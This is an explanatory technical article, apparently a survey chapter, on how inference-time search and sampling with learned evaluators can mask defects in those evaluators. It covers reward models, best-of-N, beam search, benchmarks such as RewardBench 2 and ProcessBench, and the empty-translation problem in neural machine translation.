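# When inference-time search and sampling hide defects in learned evaluators

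## Generators, evaluators and search

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. Many AI systems use this variation by having one model write several candidate answers. Usually a second model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Engineers call this extra work inference-time or test-time compute because it happens while someone is using the system, after training has ended. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero did much the same with moves before language models did it with text.

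The *generator* is the model that produces candidates, and the *evaluator* is any learned model that scores them. *Search* is the procedure that determines how many candidates to draw, which unfinished ones to continue and which finished one to return. The *search budget* is the number of samples, branches or visits the procedure may use on one problem.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance of success into two factors:

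P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system selects it, given that it exists)

More sampling raises the left-hand factor, while the right-hand factor depends on the evaluator and on how the search uses its scores. The system's accuracy measures only their product, so we can't tell from a good result alone which factor was responsible.

### Kinds of evaluator

A *reward model* takes a question and a complete answer and returns one number. Developers often train it on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and training pushes the score of the one they chose above the score of the other. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer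 to the same question. Developers can also train a reward model on answers labeled right or wrong, in which case its output can be interpreted as the probability that an answer is right.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, given the question and the steps before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) shows why this can be useful with a hypothetical model that is asked to solve 2x + 4 = 10. The model reasons that x is half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 and answers 3. The answer is correct even though the reasoning is nonsense, so an evaluator that looks only at the end may well give it a high score. To get one score for a whole solution, the system takes either the lowest step score or the average. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the minimum is 0.10 and the average is about 0.87.

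*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) points out that labelling steps by hand is slow. Developers therefore often automate it by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the known answer. This label measures the model's chance of success from that step, which is an imperfect measure of whether the step is valid because a strong model can recover from a bad one.

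A *value network* predicts the final result from an unfinished position. For example, it might estimate the probability of winning from a given board, or of reaching the right answer from four lines of algebra. A process reward model trained on the kind of automatic labels just described is close to being a value network.

A *verifier* judges whether an answer is correct. Some verifiers are learned classifiers. Others are language models prompted to check the work, and the probability of the word "Correct" can serve as the score. A verifier can also be a set of tests with no learned component. A test suite covers only the cases that someone wrote down, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives missed edge cases as a standard example of an imperfect verifier. Xiao and Zhu treat the verdicts of formal systems as fully reliable, which is fair for a proof checker but not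 for a test suite. Hand-written rules can also reject correct answers. For example, V and colleagues mention that a simple rule may fail to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes".

### Four ways to search

*Best-of-N* is the simplest. The system draws N complete answers, scores each and returns the top one. All it needs from the evaluator is that some correct answer should outscore every wrong answer to the same question. The size of the scores is irrelevant. Halve them all, or add 5 to every score on geometry problems, and the system returns exactly the same answers. (Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, does without an evaluator altogether.)

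*Rejection sampling* requires more of the evaluator. The developer sets a threshold, and the system draws candidates until one scores above it or the budget runs out. Because the system compares each score with the threshold and not with other candidates' scores, a score of 0.8 has to mean roughly the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one.

*Step-level beam search* uses the evaluator to score partial solutions. Suppose the system keeps four at a time. The generator writes four possible next steps for each, the evaluator scores the sixteen results, and the system keeps the best four, repeating until the solutions are finished. Ten steps take about 160 scores, compared with sixteen for best-of-16. The evaluator has to judge how promising each unfinished solution is, and its errors are hard to undo because the system never returns to a partial solution it has discarded, even one that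 would have led to a good answer.

*Monte Carlo tree search* does allow a return to neglected branches. It builds a tree whose root is the question or the current board, and it stores a visit count and an average value for every step it has tried. One visit, in AlphaZero's version, goes like this:

1. The system walks down from the root. At each node *s* it takes the step *a* with the largest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Q is the average value found below that step so far, P is the generator's probability for the step, N counts visits and c is a constant. The Q term favours steps that have done well, and the rest of the formula favours plausible steps that the search has hardly tried.
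2. At a node with no branches yet, the generator proposes continuations.
3. The value network scores the new position. (Older programs played on at random to the end of the game.)
4. The system works that value into the averages along the path back to the root.

When the budget runs out, the system typically plays the step with the most visits.

The evaluator has to supply values on a scale that suits the constant c, and it has to score positions that its own earlier scores helped to choose. Because the search averages these scores, one bad score among hundreds of visits hardly changes the decision, but averaging does not remove an error shared by every position in a branch. In chess or Go, the search also sometimes reaches finished games, whose known results help correct the evaluator's estimates. A search over written arguments has no such correction unless a checker provides one.

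### What a scaffold adds

Most agents wrap the model in a *scaffold*, or harness, which is the code that gives it tools, prompts, retries and checks. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a language model as a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into six parts, which present observations, manage the context, run the control loop, carry out actions, store state and files, and handle verification and governance.

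The retries and checks matter most here. A coding agent that runs the tests, hits a failure and tries again is doing something very like rejection sampling with the tests as verifier, whether or not anyone calls it that. (The attempts are no longer independent, because the error message feeds into the next one.)

Changing the scaffold alone can also change results. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, whose designers substantially improved performance on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench by redesigning the interface around an unchanged model. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A footnote adds that the company used its own harness, which changes two settings. OpenAI says these changes do not specifically target the benchmark, but the score still reflects both the model and the harness.

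### Four properties that people confuse

*Coverage*, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. It depends on the generator and the budget, and in best-of-N the evaluator doesn't affect it. Coverage can be much higher than a system's accuracy. In Iyengar's figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, coverage on the MATH benchmark reaches 98% with enough samples, while a majority vote over the same model's answers stays near 43%. Coverage also grows more slowly than the average solve rate suggests. The model's average solve rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage in ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Its actual solve rates on individual problems give 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

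*Ranking accuracy* is how often an evaluator scores the better of two candidates higher. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses the standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5. AUROC also depends on whether the pairs come from the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, Iyengar measured 0.79 with candidates pooled from all tasks and 0.75 within single tasks. The pooled figure is higher because tasks that the generator solves more often also tend to get higher scores for all their candidates. Best-of-N compares candidates only within a task, so 0.75 is the relevant figure.

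An evaluator has good *calibration* when its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed success rates. For example, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be right. Two common measures are the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), and the expected calibration error, which compares average score with success rate within bands of similar scores. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* computes both over the selected answers. These figures are useful to anyone who reads the final answer, but they don't cover the candidates that weren't selected.

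The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that the evaluator accepts. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies this rate with artificial verifiers that reject roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and a weakest setting that accepts everything. Even a low rate can leave most accepted answers wrong when correct answers are rare. For example, an evaluator might accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right one time in five, 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right one time in fifty, only 16% are. Adding judges may not help much. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark, get past at least six of eight language-model judges.

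An invented example shows how an evaluator can have one of these properties without another. A generator produces six answers to one problem, two of them right, and three evaluators each score all six. An answer passes if it scores 0.5 or more.

| | Correct? | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Answer 2 | yes | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
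| Answer 3 | no | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Answer 4 | no | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Answer 5 | no | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Answer 6 | no | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Ranking accuracy | | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Average score (true success rate 0.33) | | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| False positive rate | | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Best-of-6 returns | | a correct answer | any answer, at random | a wrong answer |

Coverage is the same in every column because the six answers include a right one. Evaluator A ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores are badly miscalibrated. B is calibrated but useless, and its false positive rate is zero only because it accepts nothing. C separates most of the right answers from the wrong ones, but it ranks one wrong answer first. Best-of-6 therefore succeeds with A and fails with C. Rejection sampling works better with C, whose accepted answers are right two-thirds of the time.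 A accepts every answer, so the system returns the first one it samples, which is right one-third of the time.

Suppose A inflates its scores like this on every problem. A developer who looks only at best-of-6 accuracy will see a system that finds a right answer whenever the generator produces one. A's inflation is a *hidden defect*, meaning a systematic gap between score and truth that does not show in the whole system's results. C's error is not hidden, because it makes the system get the problem wrong. A defect can also stay hidden because the generator seldom writes the kind of answer that the evaluator overrates.

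### Selection in current products

Laboratories have said more about selection in their benchmark runs than in their products. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. Anthropic said at the time that the deployed model did not offer this method.

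For the "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified in *Claude 4* (May 2025), Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The newsletter Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading, because users had no access to the version behind the higher scores. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used a critic model in a similar way and scored 60.6% with one attempt and 66.4% with the best of five.

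In 2025 OpenAI offered paying ChatGPT customers gpt-5-thinking-pro, which it described as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro in the same terms. The company generally treats the safety results of plain GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. In September 2026 it announced GPT-6 Astra Pro for three of its subscription plans without explaining the mechanism. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* presents a specialised reasoning mode on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not explain how the mode arrives at its answer. None of these descriptions establishes whether any parallel samples go to a learned scorer, a vote or a model that merges them.

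In June 2025, OpenAI added a feature called best-of-N to its coding agent Codex, which leaves the final choice to a person. In the announcement, as quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, OpenAI invites users to compare several responses to one task and pick the best approach.

There are three views on how much a good result from such a system shows about its evaluator. The first is that an evaluator exists to select, so it should be judged by the quality of what it helps select. The second is that good selections are weak evidence, because a strong generator or a search that tolerates scoring errors can produce them even when the scores are badly wrong. The third is that more search will expose the evaluator's errors, because a procedure that looks for high scores will eventually find candidates whose scores are too high.

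## The case for judging an evaluator by what it helps select

When a system samples sixteen answers and returns the one its evaluator scores highest, the user sees only that answer. If the evaluator scores a bad answer above a mediocre one, but scores a good answer above both, the mistake doesn't change what the user receives. Someone who judges evaluators by what they help select can reasonably ask critics of an evaluator's scores for a case where those scores gave a user a worse answer.

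Judging an evaluator by its scores alone can also mislead. Evaluator B in the example above was calibrated, yet choosing answers with it was no better than choosing at random. A developer who compared its selections with random draws from the same candidates would notice this.

### A test without a training run

The other way to test a reward model by its results is to train a generator with it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The outcome also depends on factors such as the learning rate, the length of training and the penalty for drifting away from the original generator. If the trained generator performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward model or the training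 caused the problem.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) tested reward models with best-of-N rather than PPO because best-of-N leaves the generator's weights unchanged. They point out that PPO can be unstable and slow, and that best-of-N separates the quality of the reward model from the effects of the optimiser. They tried four reward models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on generators of two sizes and with N from 2 to 256. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the selected answers. All four reward models had win rates above 50% against the baseline.

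Best-of-N also takes little compute once a developer has stored a pool of candidate answers, because each new reward model only has to score that pool. Every reward model scores the same answers, so any difference in the results comes from the reward models.

### Best-of-N as the standard for benchmarks

Most benchmarks for reward models measure ranking accuracy on answers whose quality is already known. Such a benchmark is useful only if it predicts something developers care about. Its makers often check whether the reward models that score well on it also pick good answers in best-of-N sampling.

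*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. In most subjects GPT-4o wrote both, and the bad answer could differ from the good one by a single wrong fact. Each answer came in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The hardest pairs set a right answer against a wrong one that was longer or more heavily formatted. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score, got 46.6% of these right, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

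To relate RM-Bench scores to practical use, Liu and colleagues had an open model, tulu-2-13b, write several answers to problems from MATH and from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They used each reward model to choose among the answers and measured the gain over greedy decoding, in which the generator takes the most likely next word at each step. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores generally brought larger gains in both math and programming. The paper's reported correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) comes from a separate test on generators trained with PPO and is based on only four reward models.

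Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger check with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In most areas the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25%. For the best-of-N test, an open model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which cover maths, coding, factual questions, instruction-following, reasoning and chat. Malik and colleagues then calculated how well the system would have done using each of 113 reward models to pick the answers. The correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

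They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same generator. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and the last column below gives its average on those tasks afterwards. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward models | How many | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
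| Built from Tulu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, deliberately made weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark does identify reward models bad enough to ruin PPO, but scores above about 50 are uninformative, because the nine reward models in the first row all led to nearly the same result. The bottom row is stronger evidence against choosing a reward model for training by its selections. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the seventeen at best-of-16, but the best of them raised the generator's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while a reward model that scored just 48.0 at best-of-16 raised it to 60.2.

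Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but their later training differed, and that was apparently enough to spoil PPO. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own generator, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

The published scores for these 17 reward models give a correlation of about 0.7 between the benchmark and the PPO result. Without the three deliberately weak models, it is about −0.7. The benchmark's correlation with best-of-16 falls less, from about 0.9 to about 0.7. The headline figure of 0.87 is therefore probably partly due to the wide range of quality among the 113 reward models, and it would be lower among the good ones that a developer is choosing between.

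Later benchmarks have used the same method. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses 20 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt, then compares the models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking by the results of those choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, makes the same comparison for best-of-N and PPO. Its rank correlations are weak, at 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, although two rival benchmarks did worse. On a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, it reaches about 0.92 for both. By rank correlation, the benchmark predicted PPO results slightly better than best-of-N results, the reverse of what Malik and colleagues found.

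### Choosing among an agent's attempts

The most direct recent support for the first view comes from work on agents. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary language model with no extra training, to choose among several attempts at the same task. Their main test was Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The verifier reads the trajectory of each attempt, which is the record of what the agent did and what the computer returned.

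A language model acting as judge normally writes a grade, such as 4 out of 5. Kwok and colleagues instead average twenty possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They repeat this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the record shows signs of errors. The judge scores the attempts two at a time, and the attempt that does best across these comparisons wins.

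One example shows the appeal of judging an evaluator by what it helps select. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the other, it checked its work against an altered copy of the database, and the new query failed the benchmark's hidden test. When the judge model had to give each attempt a whole-number grade from 1 to 5, the two tied in 88 of 100 trials. When it used averages over twenty grades, the successful attempt scored higher in 77 trials and lower in 23. The whole-number grades gave almost no indication of which attempt had worked, but the small differences between the averages were enough to make a fairly good choice.

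Kwok and colleagues used the same verifier, with the same settings, under three scaffolds. Each time it chose among five attempts per task.

| Scaffold | Generator | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with selection | Coverage with five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capy | GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Terminus-Kira | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (from the public leaderboard) | 79.4% | not reported |
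| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | not reported | 71.2% | not reported |

Under Capy, selection gained 3.4 points, or about three tasks out of 89. A perfect selector would have gained 9.0 points, so the verifier achieved a bit more than a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, where it chose among one attempt from each of three generators, it achieved about a quarter. It scored 78.2%, while single attempts averaged 76.1% and a perfect selector would have scored 84.4%. Using the best of the three generators every time would have scored 76.8%. These are real gains for the user, but they don't quite fit the paper's claim to recover "a large portion" of the possible improvement.

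The verifier's choices also helped under Terminus-Kira and Capy, where agents work differently and leave different-looking logs, so the method isn't tied to one scaffold's log format. The 71.2% result under Terminus-2 is weaker evidence. Kwok and colleagues compare it with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 (62.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5%), but the verifier was choosing among attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex, and they give no figure for that model on its own. Part or all of the difference could therefore come from the generator. A separate test under Terminus-2, with twenty attempts per task, does have a proper baseline, and selection raised accuracy from 52.6% to 67.4%.

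Kwok and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the verifier reasons about the final state of the task and the agent's progress rather than patterns specific to one scaffold. It is plausible that the verifier doesn't rely on scaffold-specific patterns, but the results don't establish that it reasons about state and progress. It could also choose well by relying on cues that appear under every scaffold, such as whether the agent ran a test and reported that it passed. All three scaffolds also ran the same set of tasks, and the generator changed along with the scaffold, so the comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of work or about the effect of changing only the scaffold or only the generator.

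The verifier also errs more often than the final accuracies suggest. On pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same Terminal-Bench task, it scored the successful one higher about 78% of the time. Averaging repeated scores removes random noise, but as Kwok and colleagues note, it leaves any consistent bias in place.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, later re-examined the method on attempts that Kwok's team had released for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated version with 89 tasks. In 50 tasks all five attempts had succeeded, and in three none had. Only the other 36 tests a selector at all. With a newer model as the verifier and scores taken from its written grades, the method found a successful attempt in 24 of the 36. The strongest configuration that Kwok's team has published, which uses the probabilities, comes to about 28. That is an accuracy of 88% over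 all the tasks and about 78% over those where the choice mattered. (Sun and colleagues were proposing a rival verifier, which runs its own checks and got 30.)

They also found that 139 of the 180 scores for attempts at these 36 tasks lay between 0.45 and 0.55. For someone who judges an evaluator by what it helps select, this bunching is harmless if the scores rank the attempts correctly. But in 14 of the tasks the top two scores were less than 0.02 apart, so a small disturbance could change which attempt the system returns.

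### What a good result vouches for

Judging an evaluator by what it helps select is sound for the use being tested. A team that ships best-of-16 sampling wants to know whether users get better answers, and a best-of-16 test on the right questions will show whether they do. But the result does not show that the evaluator is reliable in other uses.

The PPO runs give the clearest warning that an evaluator that works well in one role may fail in another. Malik and colleagues' best evaluators for selection were nearly useless for training the generator, although both jobs use the same scores. Even within search, choosing a finished answer differs from scoring steps, and best-of-8 results can make a process reward model look good when it judges individual steps poorly.

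The choice of evaluator can also depend on the budget. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, with the smaller of the two generators, the 410-million-parameter reward model gave its best results at N = 64, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model gave its best at N = 8, after which results levelled off or slipped. Two developers who each tested at a single budget could therefore prefer different reward models.

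A reward model's performance in one domain does not always predict its performance in another. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the maths part of their benchmark predicted best-of-16 results in maths and coding well. Results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, were less closely related to results on the other tasks. A reward model that chooses well among proofs may therefore be mediocre at judging whether an answer obeyed a word limit.

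Finally, the result depends on which generator wrote the candidates. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger generators but gave them up because too many of the 16 answers were right, which left the reward models few chances to choose a wrong one. A generator with a uniform style can also hide a reward model's defects. Liu and colleagues showed that many reward models favour long, formatted answers, but this bias has few chances to affect the choice when the generator formats all its answers alike. The same reward model could choose much worse from a pool of answers from several generators, so a team that changes its generator has to run the test again.

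## The case that good selections conceal bad evaluators

On the second view, a good result is weak evidence about the evaluator, even with the right generator, budget and domain, because the rest of the system can hide a serious fault in the evaluator's scores. This can happen in three ways.

Selection may not depend on the property that is faulty. In the invented example, Evaluator A inflated all its scores and still picked a right answer, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The inflation does harm only when someone applies a threshold to the scores or shows them to users as probabilities.

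The search may be too weak to reach the candidates that the evaluator overrates. Suppose the generator produces a certain kind of bad answer once in a million tries, and the evaluator scores it very highly. A system that draws sixteen answers per problem will almost never sample one.

Finally, the measure of success may reward the same mistake that the evaluator makes. An evaluator might approve bad reasoning whenever the final answer is right. If the developer also checks only final answers, each of these mistakes counts as a success.

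Drawing more candidates can expose the rare answer that the evaluator overrates. It won't expose inflated scores that leave the ranking unchanged, because best-of-N selects only by rank. Nor will it expose a mistake that the test shares with the evaluator.

### The empty translation

Machine translation offers a well-documented case of a search that was too weak to reach the fault. A neural translation model writes a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token, including a stop symbol that ends the sentence. The score of a whole translation is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

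log P(translation) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + … + log P(stop, given all the tokens)

Every term also depends on the source sentence. The same model therefore both generates and evaluates translations, and the system searches for one with a high score.

No system can score every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of twenty tokens or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems therefore used beam search, which extends the few highest-scoring partial translations one token at a time. This worked well, but only up to a certain beam width. A wider beam generally finds translations with higher scores, but beyond that width the translations get worse. Koehn and Knowles described this in 2017, and researchers came to call it the beam search curse.

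In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the translation that the model scored highest. A translation's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are never above zero, so adding a token can never raise the score. Their search starts with the score of beam search's translation. It then follows one partial translation at a time and abandons it once its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far, since no continuation could raise it. This is slow, but it always finds the highest-scoring translation.

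They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of the English-German test set from WMT15, the 2015 round of an annual translation competition. The model was a Transformer, the architecture most language models also use. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the words of a translation with those of a human reference. Higher scores are better.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
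|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (a beam of 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the top-scoring translation was empty, containing only a stop symbol. Beam search had never returned an empty translation, and even with a beam of 100 it missed the top-scoring translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

An empty translation can outscore a good one. Suppose a good translation has twenty tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, so the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the probability of stopping immediately is 1 in 10,000, the empty translation scores higher, even though the right first token is 6,000 times as likely as the stop symbol. A beam search of width 10 misses the empty translation because the stop symbol isn't among the ten most likely first tokens. The problem is worse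 for longer sentences because each additional token lowers the good translation's score. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the top-scoring translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

Two other architectures had the same problem, scoring an empty translation highest for 47.7% and 41.2% of the sentences. A larger, highly optimised Transformer that the researchers had entered in the 2018 competition did so for 25.8%.

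Stahlberg and Byrne also tried excluding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, which ruled out empty ones, but many of the new highest-scoring translations were still less than half the source's length. When they fixed the length to that of the human reference, exact search reached a BLEU score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences (about half of the test set). The highest-scoring translation of the right length was usually good, so the main fault was in how the model scored translations of different lengths relative to each other. They concluded that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors".

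### Was the model at fault?

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, replied that beam search supplies a useful bias. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of its probability. Exact search will accept one very surprising token, such as an immediate stop, if the total surprisal is lower than that of a longer sequence of ordinary tokens. Beam search rarely does, because it discards unlikely options at every step, so surprisal is spread more evenly across each sentence. Some cognitive scientists think human speakers also prefer to spread information evenly.

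They made the bias explicit by adding a penalty to the score. For a beam of one, the search looks for the translation that maximises

log P(translation) − λ × Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that point)²

When λ is zero, this is exact search, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes greedy search. They proved a similar result for wider beams. With a suitable λ, exact search came close to the BLEU of the best beam search. Related penalties also removed most of the harm from wide beams. On 1,000 test sentences, the BLEU of ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 with a beam of 5 to 14.7 with a beam of 500, while several penalised versions stayed near 36.

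This is a good defence of beam search, but it does little to defend the model as an evaluator. If good translations need a penalty that the model's scores do not include, the search was making up for that omission, much as search in a Go program can make up for a value network's mistakes. Meister and colleagues themselves call these models poorly calibrated.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, offer a better defence of the model. They argue that the mistake is to look for the single most probable translation. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so the model has to divide its probability among them, and even the most likely one gets very little. When they sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from text similar to the training data, the distinct translations covered only 16% to 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. Coverage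 was much lower on other text. The random samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, whereas beam search output was usually too short.

They recommend *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which samples many translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation does badly because it resembles none of the rest. In their tests, an approximate version gave competitive results with the same kind of model, so the model's probabilities were useful when the system used them differently.

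*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show that the most probable output can be bad even if the model is perfect. Imagine that there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and that a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output a probability of ε/10. The bad outputs become the most probable once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Just above that rate, sampling will almost never produce a bad output, but exact search will return one every time. If there were only twenty good outputs, as there might be when translating a short sentence, the bad ones would have to make up more than a third of the data to become the most probable.

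If this explanation is right, the problem should be smaller in tasks with few acceptable answers. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same architecture for both. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and then dropped sharply. Correction quality levelled off at a beam of about 10 and did not drop with wider beams, where the search always found the top-scoring correction.

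The model's probabilities were therefore a fairly good description of how people translate but a poor score to maximise. That is a defect in the evaluator for a system that returns the highest-scoring candidate, even if the model did exactly what it was trained to do.

It is also a defect that developers can reduce. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, changed the training so that the model judges separately whether each possible token could continue a valid translation. Two good translations then no longer have to share probability. They compared the new model with an ordinary one on German-English translation:

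| Model | BLEU with a beam of 4 | BLEU with exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.6 | 23.7 |
| Changed training | 39.3 | 39.1 |

A developer who tested only with a beam of 4 would slightly prefer the ordinary model and have no reason to suspect anything was wrong with it.

An evaluator can stop giving empty translations its top score and still have other faults. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that one change to the training data cut the share of top-scoring translations that were empty from 64.7% to 0.9%, but by their measures the model's ranking still had much room for improvement. Among the ten highest-scoring translations, standard models ranked good and bad ones little better than chance. They also compared the ten translations the model scored highest overall with the ten that beam search found, using a quality scale where zero is average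 and 100 is very strong. With a standard Chinese-English model, the true top ten scored −75 and beam search's ten scored 19, but the model ranked the translations within each set about equally well. Beam search had improved the result by leaving out bad candidates that the model scored highly.

Yoshida and colleagues later found the same fault in general language models. They used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. With LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, that response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Most users never see this, because language models usually sample their answers instead of searching for the most probable one.

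Beam search remains common in translation, including with large language models, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). Wide beams can also make a model less likely to answer in the language the user requested. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested how reliably the model Command R does this when the request is written in a different language. For languages outside the Indo-European family, Command R's score fell from 73.9 with greedy search to 65.6 with a beam of 10.

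### Right answers from wrong steps

The translation systems used the generator's own probability as the evaluator. Alibaba's Qwen team studied separate evaluators trained to judge mathematical reasoning, and argued that a test based on the evaluators' selections had rewarded a mistake the evaluators made.

The team had first built *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a direct test of whether an evaluator can find errors. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open models wrote to maths problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from three harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The evaluator has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. In one example, the problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses a false rule, that cos θ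 equals cos(180° − θ), which leads towards 28° instead of the correct answer, 152°. The evaluator should mark the step that uses the false rule.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. At least three had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because even five experts did not reach that agreement. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

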